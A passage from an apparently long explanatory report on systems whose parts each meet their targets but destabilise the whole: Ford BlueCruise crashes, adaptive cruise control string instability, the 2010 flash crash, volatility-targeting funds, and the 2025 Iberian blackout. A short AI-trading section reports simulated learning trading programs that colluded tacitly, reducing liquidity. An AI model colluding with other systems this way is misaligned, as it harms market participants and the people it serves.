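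They therefore tested whether the monitor could distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. In a stationary Mach-E, a volunteer sat in the same position and looked at a phone held above the wheel, first upright and then sideways. Both times the system classified him as looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen. The test used one volunteer and does not prove that she was reading her phone, but it shows she could have done so without an alert.

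### Design, limitations and misuse

The two cars behaved alike, but the state of their drivers differed.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 75 mph, limit 70 | 72 mph, limit 45 |
| ACC braking | None | None |
| Emergency braking | On, but did not activate | On, but did not activate |
| Monitor's classification in the last 5 s | Attentive | Attentive |
| Last alert before impact | 8 s | 26 s |
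| Driver | No signs of intoxication, using the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |

In much of this, the system worked as designed. BlueCruise held the speed and the lane, ACC was not meant to brake for a stationary vehicle at these speeds, and the alert timer reset when it was supposed to. The only clear malfunction was in a module of the San Antonio car that should have recorded the crash. Without its data, nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda.

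Emergency braking reached the limits of its sensors. In Philadelphia, the system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 s before impact, with a confidence of zero, when braking required five. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 s. The Mach-E had performed well in standard emergency braking tests, but those with a stopped car covered speeds only up to 25 mph in the United States and 50 mph in Europe. At the posted limit of 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been within the European test range, and the NTSB concluded that its warning and braking would have been more likely to help.

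Ford let drivers choose speeds at which these protections were weak. An optional feature, Intelligent ACC, adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that Intelligent ACC was off in the Philadelphia crash because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most the feature would have allowed in the 45 mph work zone. This inference assumes that the camera read the work-zone signs. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though the drivers in both crashes had left it on.

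The Philadelphia driver misused the system by driving impaired and speeding, and she might well have crashed without any automation, so her case is weaker evidence that automation erodes a driver's attention. The San Antonio crash is more troubling because neither alcohol nor an attempt to deceive the monitor is needed to explain it. An experienced owner looked repeatedly at a screen built into the car, and each recorded look was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, and linked their distraction to overreliance on the automation.

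Ford told the NTSB that its cautious response to stationary objects balances missed hazards against false alarms, and that the rest of the industry does the same. The manual also told drivers that they were responsible for keeping their eyes on the road "at all times". The argument about false alarms is strong, since a car that brakes hard for a bridge at 75 mph can cause a crash. But this caution makes the driver's attention more important, and the timer did little to maintain it. Ford did restrict hands-free driving to suitable roads and use a camera to track the driver's gaze, and the NTSB counted both as improvements on some earlier systems. In the fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

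### Counting glances instead of resetting a timer

A monitor can add up the time a driver spends looking away instead of restarting the count at every glance back at the road. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, requires this for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 s at a time, or for a total of 10 s within any 30 s. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least 2 s. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.8 s and glanced up for 0.2 s would get a warning after about 11 s, whereas Ford's timer would never have issued one.

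It is unclear whether this would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The 3 s limit would have brought the last alert forward by at least two seconds, but the driver had already responded to one alert by looking up and then going back to the screen. A further warning would have had to come at least 3.6 s before impact to help him stop in time. The total would have reached 10 s by then if he had not looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch since the first alert. If he had, the recorded glances add up to only 6.4 to 9.4 s, and there might have been no further warning.

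Even under this rule, a driver could spend almost 80% of the time looking away, in short glances, without reaching the threshold if a 2 s look at the road resets the whole count. Euro NCAP also requires the monitor to detect a phone held at certain positions on the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tests how accurately monitors follow the eyes and head and whether they detect a phone-like object in the driver's hands. It also tests whether a driver can fool the steering sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

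Designers can also give the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with the system, though the car follows the centre of the lane less precisely. As with the proportional controller, the system loses some accuracy, but the driver remains a better backup. The method does not work for hands-free systems, which are popular because the driver has less to do.

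The NTSB recommended that Ford make its driver monitor add up short distractions and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and that it keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. These recommendations cover only new vehicles. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require better driver monitors and automation data recording in all new cars with partial automation. On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation and requested replies within 90 days. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations.

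European regulators have gone further on monitoring, requiring systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. NHTSA has studied driver monitors but had set no performance standard for them by the time of the NTSB's investigation. In 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding automation data to crash recorders. Its work since then has mainly concerned Tesla. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also requires an attentive driver. NHTSA was concerned that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act, citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving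 Teslas.

NHTSA has also made a rule that would reduce dependence on drivers. From September 2029, emergency braking in most new cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that if the San Antonio car had braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74, reducing the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

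### Whether partial automation changes crash rates

Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. It may prevent some crashes by braking sooner or by keeping a tired driver in lane, and cause others by making drivers less attentive. The balance depends on both effects. If the system handles a share A of dangerous events, and the driver fails to deal with a proportion m of the rest, then

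crashes per dangerous event = (1 − A) × m.

If the system handles 95% of such events, the driver can become up to 20 times more likely to miss one before crashes become more frequent than with no automation. But Ford's ACC handles almost no events in which the car approaches a stationary vehicle at more than 65 mph, so any loss of attention there adds to the risk unless emergency braking compensates. Partial automation could therefore reduce minor collisions in traffic while making a rare and severe kind of crash more likely.

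In the most direct comparison cited by the NTSB, cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates overall than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The study, by Cicchino (2024) at the IIHS, covered Nissan and BMW cars from 2013 to 2019 and allowed for differences such as headlight quality. Cicchino concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature rather than a safety feature. The finding does not show that partial automation increases crashes, and it may not apply to newer hands-free systems, which perform better but may also leave drivers less attentive.

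Crash reports to NHTSA cannot settle the question either. Manufacturers must report certain serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds before the crash, but only if they know about them. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its cases from data the cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The difference reflects how manufacturers find out about crashes at least as much as how safe their cars are. To compare crash rates, researchers would also need to know how far people drive with the automation on, and on which roads.

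## Controllers that are each correct and unstable together

When one car on adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows another, every speed change by the front car disturbs the gap that the rear car's controller maintains. Even if each controller smoothly returns its own car to the target gap, light braking at the front of a line of cars can become hard braking at the back. No car in the line has a fault, and an engineer who tested one car behind a leader moving at a steady speed would not find the problem.

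### How a speed change grows from car to car

A line of cars is string stable if no speed disturbance grows as it passes from car to car, and string unstable otherwise. String stability is a stricter requirement than local stability, which *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) defines as the ability of one follower to return to its correct gap behind a leader moving at constant speed.

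Suppose the car ahead slows by 3 m/s and stays at the lower speed. With a time gap of 1.5 s, the follower should end up 4.5 m closer, because its target gap shrinks as it slows. But if the follower brakes so gently that it is 6 m closer when the two speeds match, it must drop below the leader's speed for a while to restore the extra 1.5 m. The next car then faces a drop of more than 3 m/s.

A common model of ACC makes this precise:

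acceleration = k1(gap − η − T·v) + k2(speed of the car ahead − v).

Here v is the car's own speed, η is the gap it would keep at a standstill, and T is the target time gap. The first bracket is the tracking error. The gains k1 and k2 set how strongly the car responds to that error and to the difference in speed.

Let the leader's speed swing slightly above and below a steady value, at ω radians per second. The follower's speed then swings at the same rate. Differentiating the model once replaces the changing gap with the speed difference, and the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's comes out as

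ratio² = (k1² + k2²ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1T + k2)²ω²).

The swing does not grow if the bottom of this fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k1²T² + 2k1k2T − 2k1 ≥ 0.

The ω² term helps with fast swings but vanishes for very slow ones. The line is therefore stable against swings of every speed only if

k1T² + 2k2T ≥ 2.

With k1 = k2 = 0.2 and T = 1.5 s, the left side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, so the line is unstable. With these gains, stability would require a time gap of about 2.3 s. The standstill gap η does not appear in the condition, so adding a few metres to the gap at every speed would not help.

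An unstable line amplifies only some swings in speed. With these gains and a 1.5 s gap, swings that repeat in less than about 14 s die out, and slower ones grow. The table shows the size of a 1 m/s swing after it has passed through seven followers.

| Time for one full swing | T = 1.5 s (unstable) | T = 2.4 s (stable) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.04 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 20 s | 2.2 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 60 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

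This explains a seemingly contradictory result. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted the model to a 2015 luxury electric car and found it string unstable. Yet simulated lines of moderate length damped some disturbances. A short test with the wrong kind of braking could make an unstable system appear stable.

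### Tests on real cars

In the most cited test, *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car that followed set speed patterns. They fitted the model above to each car, with an added sensing delay of 0.15 to 0.99 s, and found all seven string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. With their fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, where stability requires 2, so these cars would be unstable even with no delay.

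They then put seven identical cars in a line at the shortest setting, behind a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each follower slowed more than the one in front, and the last car slowed by 25 mph. The slowdown grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car's speed fell below the minimum for its ACC, which disengaged and left the driver in control. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown that would have left the ACC engaged, so simulations based on it may understate the instability.

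In the linear model, braking grows from car to car by the same factor as changes in speed. If that factor is 1.23 and the lead car brakes at 1 m/s², the seventh follower would have to brake at about 4.2 m/s², more than the 3.5 m/s² that the ISO standard allows ACC at high speed. A gentle slowdown that ACC handles easily in the first follower could therefore require a driver further back to intervene. While the line drives at a steady speed, every tracking error is close to zero, and a driver cannot tell from the gap ahead how many of the cars in front are using ACC.

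Korbmacher and colleagues blame the instability on manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. In one of the road tests they review, Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring almost 500 km on public roads in 2019. Lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that there was a risk of collision. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that current cars may fail even the simpler requirement of platoon stability, which concerns a limited group of cars.

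Newer cars have not clearly solved the problem. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving*, tested a 2024 Ford Mustang Mach-E and two 2023 Kia Niros behind a Lexus on a straight road in Georgia. With ACC on, the variation in speed generally increased from the first follower to the last. One-pedal mode, in which the car brakes with its motor as soon as the driver releases the accelerator, reduced the variation in some conditions, especially during large speed changes at low speed. The line had only three followers, and because the Ford and the Kias had different ACC systems, part of the increase may come from the order of the cars.

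Electric cars seem to follow more smoothly than combustion cars. In *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared 269 pairs of cars in which the follower was an electric car using ACC with 57 in which it was a combustion car using ACC. The electric cars varied their speed less and kept shorter gaps. But a car can follow more smoothly than others and still amplify disturbances from the car ahead, so this comparison does not show that the electric cars are string stable.

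### Whether human drivers do better

Replacing human drivers with ACC adds no new danger if people amplify disturbances as much as ACC does, but the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 25 people drove in a line at about 39 km/h, and small disturbances faded before they could form a wave. A simulated line of ACC cars behind a similar leader produced six bands of slow traffic. The paper attributes the difference to spacing. ACC keeps a nearly constant time gap. People leave larger gaps, which above a certain point grow more than proportionally with speed, and this leaves spare distance to absorb a slowdown.

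That comparison is between real people and a model of ACC with settings from the older cars in the 2019 tests. Other human drivers have done much worse. In an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. In the Georgia test, too, the second follower's speed varied more than the first's when people drove by hand. Gunter and colleagues cautioned that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

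How much a disturbance grows also depends on speed and the mix of vehicles. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted a car-following model to recorded trips by human-driven and automated vehicles, then calculated how lines of 100 vehicles would respond to a disturbance. At the 95th percentile, the disturbance would grow by the end of the line to about 3.5 times its original size at 10 m/s, about 1.4 times at 20 m/s and less than 1.05 times at 30 m/s. Growth of 3.5 times over 100 vehicles is about 1.3% per vehicle, which a test with two or three cars could easily miss.

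These growth rates are far below the 23% per car in the platoon test, partly because the fitted model has no reaction delay and the platoon test used the shortest gap setting. In the calculation, automated vehicles kept shorter time gaps than people at 20 and 30 m/s, so a road with more of them could carry more traffic. But once the road became too crowded, the flow fell more sharply, especially where automated vehicles drove in clusters. A traffic authority might overlook this trade-off because the road would be carrying the most traffic just before the flow fell.

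### Making the line stable

The simplest remedy is a longer time gap, but it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. Suppose each car needs 10 m at a standstill, including the gap in front. At 25 m/s, a lane then carries about 1,900 cars an hour with a time gap of 1.5 s and about 1,330 with 2.3 s. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a longer gap, which creates new disturbances.

A production car that reacts faster can be stable without a much longer gap, at least in slow traffic. On German motorways in November 2023, researchers tested a car approved to drive itself in congestion at up to 60 km/h. When the car ahead slowed, the test car typically slowed by 0.83 times as much with the self-driving system on. With ordinary ACC, it slowed by 1.31 times as much. The typical time gaps were similar, at 1.6 s and 1.5 s, but the self-driving system reacted in 0.8 s and ACC in 2.6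 s. The manufacturer takes responsibility for the driving only when the self-driving system is on, which may be related to that system's faster response.

*Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* describes a production car whose radar also responds to the second car ahead. This improved string stability by only about 10%, although it doubled the shortest time to collision, a measure of how close the car came to a crash. Exchanging data by radio works better, but few cars on the road can do it. Milanés and Shladover (2014) found that four cars were string unstable on ordinary ACC but stable when they communicated.

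### A sell program that followed trading volume

ACC's target covers the gap to the car ahead but not the effect on the car behind. A controller with such a target can meet it while passing a larger disturbance to its neighbours than it received. Voltage controllers on a power grid can disturb one another in this way, as can programs that resend failed requests to an overloaded server. In financial markets, each program's trades change the prices and volumes that other programs respond to.

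On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010) reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Traders were already nervous and buyers were few when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

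The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The program counted these trades as ordinary volume, so it sold faster.

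The size of this feedback depends on how often traders resell each contract. Suppose unrelated trading produces a volume B per minute, and each contract the program sells leads to h further trades among intermediaries. If the selling rate settles, it satisfies

s = 0.09 × (B + (1 + h)s).

With no reselling, s is about 0.10B. With five resales per contract, s doubles to about 0.20B, and with nine it reaches 0.9B. Above about ten, the selling never reaches a steady rate and keeps accelerating. The program hits its 9% target in every case.

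Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-mini fell by more than 5%. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, though the program kept selling for several more minutes, finishing about 20 minutes after it started. Once in the twelve months before the crash, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using methods that also took price and time into account.

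The program's role is disputed. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that the order made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract and less than 9% of the volume during its execution, and that more than half of the selling took place while prices were rising. The regulators' own figures are consistent with the last point, since the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. But this doesn't rule out the program as a cause. Staying below 9% shows only that it met its target, and 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes was still a lot to sell in a market that had almost run out of buyers.

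Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Like the sell program, they were following their usual rules in an unusual market. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They alleged that his large spoof orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but their part in the crash is also disputed. The best-supported account is that a large program sold without regard to price into a market with few buyers, and that other traders' responses made the fall much worse.

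### Funds that aim for steady risk

The sell program was one large order. Volatility targeting can make many funds sell at the same time without any of them placing an unusual order. Volatility measures how much prices move, usually as a percentage per year. A fund that wants steady risk holds more shares when volatility is low and fewer when it is high:

holding = fund's capital × target volatility / measured volatility.

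For a fund with $100 million and a target of 10%, the rule gives these figures.

| Measured volatility | Holding | Sale if volatility rises by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $125 million | $13.9 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $9.1 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $2.4 million |

The fund borrows to hold assets worth more than its capital. During a long calm period, its measured risk stays on target while its holding grows, so the same rise in volatility would trigger a larger sale. A one-point rise from 8% volatility forces a sale almost six times as large as a one-point rise from 20%. If many funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down, which raises measured volatility and forces more sales. Like a speed disturbance in a line of cars, the selling dies out if each round is smaller than the last and escalates if each round is larger.

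The rule makes sense for a single fund. Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues (2018) found in *The Impact of Volatility Targeting* that it made extreme returns less likely across many types of asset and improved returns relative to risk for shares. Their calculation takes past prices as given, which is reasonable for one small fund, but it cannot show what would happen to prices if most investors adopted the rule.

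Related products provide the clearest example of this kind of feedback. On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices, rose by 20 points to 37. Sushko and Turner (2018), in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, traced much of the rise to funds that promised investors a fixed multiple of the daily change in VIX futures. Some of these funds gained when volatility rose and others lost, but both kinds had to buy futures after a rise to restore their promised multiple. Their buying late in the day pushed futures prices up further, which forced the funds to buy more. One fund that bet on calm markets lost more than 90% of its value, and its issuer closed it.

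Volatility-targeting funds in shares probably pose a smaller risk than this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the assets in such strategies at about half a trillion dollars in 2017, a small amount beside the US stock market. Many funds also cap their borrowing, or spread out their sales by averaging volatility over weeks. These limits reduce the feedback, but a slower average also keeps holdings large for longer after danger has risen. How much the funds would sell in a crisis depends on their combined holdings and on who is willing to buy, and no single fund's target includes either factor.

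### Trading with AI

AI could strengthen these interactions if many firms use similar models that respond to news in the same way. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025), in *Financial Stability in Focus*, warned that AI might lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. The IMF (2024), in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. Faster trading does not prove that the funds sold together, and they were still a small part of the market.

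Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which trading programs learned by trial and error. Each program's only goal was to make money for itself. The programs learned to avoid competing hard with one another, without communicating or being told to cooperate. This raised their profits but made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

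In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) report more reassuring behaviour. They ran classic laboratory experiments on herding with large language models as the traders. Each trader has some private information and can also see what others have done. The models relied mostly on their own information and herded less than people had. But they could be led to herd when herding was the most profitable choice and the instructions explicitly guided them towards maximising profit.

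These laboratory results suggest that the instructions matter as well as the model, so a regulator who knows only which model a firm uses could not predict how the firm will trade in a crisis. With volatility targeting, the regulator could calculate the forced sales from the rule and the size of the funds. A learned strategy has no such formula, and testing it alone on past prices would leave out other traders' reactions to it. The laboratory results cannot show how much AI programs already move real markets together.

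## A power grid within its limits and close to disconnection

Equipment on a power grid interacts through voltage, as trading programs interact through prices. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain made power plants disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. The voltage on Spain's main transmission network was still within its operating limit when the first plants disconnected. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity.

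### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. A household socket in Europe supplies 230 volts, while Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400,000 volts (400 kV). Voltage that is too high can damage equipment, so power plants have protection devices that disconnect the plant from the grid when voltage exceeds a set threshold.

Grids use alternating current, which changes direction many times a second. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does work such as turning a motor or heating a room. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), moves energy into the magnetic and electric fields of equipment and back out in every cycle, so on average it delivers no energy. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage (Bialek, 2026,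 *Iberian blackout*).

The reason is in the timing of the current. Current that carries reactive power to a coil lags a quarter of a cycle behind the voltage. As it passes through the line's own magnetic field, it causes a voltage drop that is in step with the supply, so the whole drop subtracts from the voltage at the far end. Current that carries active power causes a drop that is a quarter of a cycle out of step, which hardly changes the size of the voltage. The total drop along a line is roughly

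(R × active power + X × reactive power) / voltage,

where R is the line's resistance and X is its reactance, the opposition that comes from its magnetic field. On high-voltage lines, X is often about ten times R. Take a 100 km line at 400 kV with a resistance of 3 ohms and a reactance of 30 ohms. Absorbing 100 Mvar at the far end lowers the voltage there by about 7.5 kV. Drawing 100 MW of active power lowers it by only 0.75 kV.

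A line also produces and absorbs reactive power itself. It produces a nearly constant amount, which depends on its voltage, and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose the line in the example produces 65 Mvar. When it carries 900 MW, it absorbs about 152 Mvar, or 87 Mvar more than it produces. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each carries 450 MW and absorbs only 38 Mvar, and together they produce 54 Mvar more than they absorb. Connecting the second line therefore adds about 141 Mvar, which raises the voltage. Lightly loaded grids tend to have high voltage for the same reason.

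### Plants with a fixed power factor

Conventional power stations have spinning generators with automatic regulators that adjust reactive power to hold a voltage target. Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can also adjust reactive power to hold a voltage target. Spanish rules instead required these plants to run at a fixed power factor, keeping reactive power in a set ratio to active power.

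At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it generates. If the grid voltage climbs from 410 to 430 kV while the plant's output stays at 100 MW, it still absorbs 20 Mvar. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, which raises the voltage even if it is already too high. The tracking error is zero throughout, because the target is the ratio of reactive to active power.

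Solar and wind plants can change their output within seconds when prices or schedules change. A conventional generator nearby could compensate by absorbing more reactive power, but only ten conventional plants were providing this kind of control in Spain that day, according to Bialek. Most of them were in the centre and north, while much of the solar power was in the south-west. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a generator in the north could do little about the voltage in Badajoz.

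### The last half hour

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises the findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the 472-page report in more detail.

Power and voltage oscillated across the grid twice before the collapse. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, repeated about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced it to inverters in southern Spain, and Bialek blames the controls of a single solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower and of a familiar kind in which Spain and Portugal swing against the eastern end of the European grid.

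Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure for damping oscillations. They cut exports from Spain to France and reconnected transmission lines inside Spain, ten of them at 400 kV by Bialek's count. The oscillations died down, but each line now carried less power, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32 the grid was calm and the voltage had settled below 420 kV.

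| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small ones by a further 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
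| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

At 20 Mvar per 100 MW, the first cut of 500 MW would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. Absorption also fell when rooftop solar panels switched off because of the high voltage. Homes that had been using their own solar power then drew more from the grid, but this replaced power that had been flowing across the transmission network, so some transmission lines carried less power and absorbed less. Then a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The voltage rose again, and the next plants reached their thresholds.

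The emergency system made this worse. As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic devices disconnected customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The devices worked as designed, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of generation. With fewer customers connected, the lines carried even less power and the voltage rose further.

### How much room the limits left

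Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spain required power plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The table shows the margin between each operating limit and these two disconnection voltages. The second row shows the margins Spain would have had with Portugal's limit.

| Operating limit | Plants that may disconnect above 435 kV | Plants that may disconnect above 440 kV |
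|---|---|---|
| 435 kV (Spain) | 0 kV | 5 kV |
| 420 kV (Portugal) | 15 kV | 20 kV |

An operator could therefore hold the voltage at its permitted maximum and have no margin before some plants disconnected. At 12:32 on 28 April, the voltage was below 420 kV, which left a margin of at least 15 kV for any plant with the correct settings. But many plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules required, and the operator did not know how much lower.

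At 12:32 only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected, so they could have absorbed much more reactive power. But operators in Spain had to choose which reactors to connect and then switch them by hand, and the first large disconnection came less than a minute after the voltage began its final rise. In the panel's simulations, more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. The grid at 12:32 was therefore probably in a latent hazard state, because an ordinary fall in renewable output was enough to start a collapse that the available responses were too slow to stop.

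Spain lost its entire grid without a recorded voltage violation under Europe's incident criteria. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the panel's assessment that none of the oscillations breached a criterion. The voltage was above 1.1 times its nominal value, or 440 kV, for 16 seconds, but the criteria count a violation only after 30 seconds.

### Equipment that followed the rules and equipment that did not

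The panel found many interacting causes, none of which would have brought down the grid alone. The equipment did what the rules required in some of these causes but not in others.

| Equipment | What it did | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants | Kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | The same fixed ratio |
| Some conventional generators | Matched the required reactive power less than 75% of the time | A match at least 75% of the time, with no penalty for missing it |
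| Protection at many plants | Disconnected at too low a voltage, in some cases without any delay | Staying connected up to 435 or 440 kV |
| Shunt reactors | Waited for operators to connect them by hand | No automatic switching |

The blackout is a mixed case. The fixed power factor is a clear example of a controller meeting its target while making the larger system less stable, and the damping procedure also worked while using up margin. But some conventional generators did not provide the voltage support the operator was counting on, and plants with the wrong protection settings disconnected when they should have stayed on. The rules were partly at fault for the missing voltage support. They did not specify how quickly a conventional generator had to respond to a change in voltage, so a generator could have passed the 75% test and still been too slow.

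Nobody has established how much each group contributed. According to pv magazine, the panel could not explain some of the early disconnections because the companies had no fault records. It is therefore uncertain whether the grid would have survived if every plant had followed its rules. More spinning machinery would have added inertia, because heavy rotors resist changes in speed. That would not have been enough, since in the simulations Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia.

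Portugal required wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and no Portuguese generator disconnected before 12:33:18. By then Spain had lost all three blocks of generation. This suggests that voltage control by renewables helps prevent disconnections, but the comparison is rough because the voltage rise started in southern Spain, so Portuguese plants did not face the same conditions.

### Blame and reform

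Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, denies that it was at fault. In its own investigation, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the combination of events went far beyond the loss of a single element, which is what the usual security rule requires a grid to survive. Red Eléctrica (2025) later pointed out that the first disconnections happened in local networks it does not run, while the transmission voltage was within the limit. This is accurate, but it is a weak defence because a voltage can be within the 435 kV limit and still leave no room before plants disconnect.

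In defence of renewable plants, solar industry associations stress that the law did not allow them to take part in voltage control, according to pv Europe. Conventional generators can argue that they warned the operator. In a parliamentary inquiry recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, a speaker said that Iberdrola and other companies had told the operator about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened.

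*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, says that Red Eléctrica had identified the weakness in the fixed power factor rule before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Spain revised the rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, and Red Eléctrica has since begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

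The panel recommends further, voluntary measures. Plants would stop using fixed power factor wherever possible, Spain would keep its transmission voltage between 380 and 420 kV, and operators would automate shunt reactors and check protection settings. The panel also wants emergency systems that can respond to a fast rise in voltage.

Extra margin also costs money, and an operator in Red Eléctrica's position can lose money for keeping too much as well as too little. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has relied more on gas-fired plants to stabilise the grid. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that CNMC, the Spanish regulator, cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, citing this use of gas and poor forecasts. The regulator is also pursuing Red Eléctrica over the blackout.

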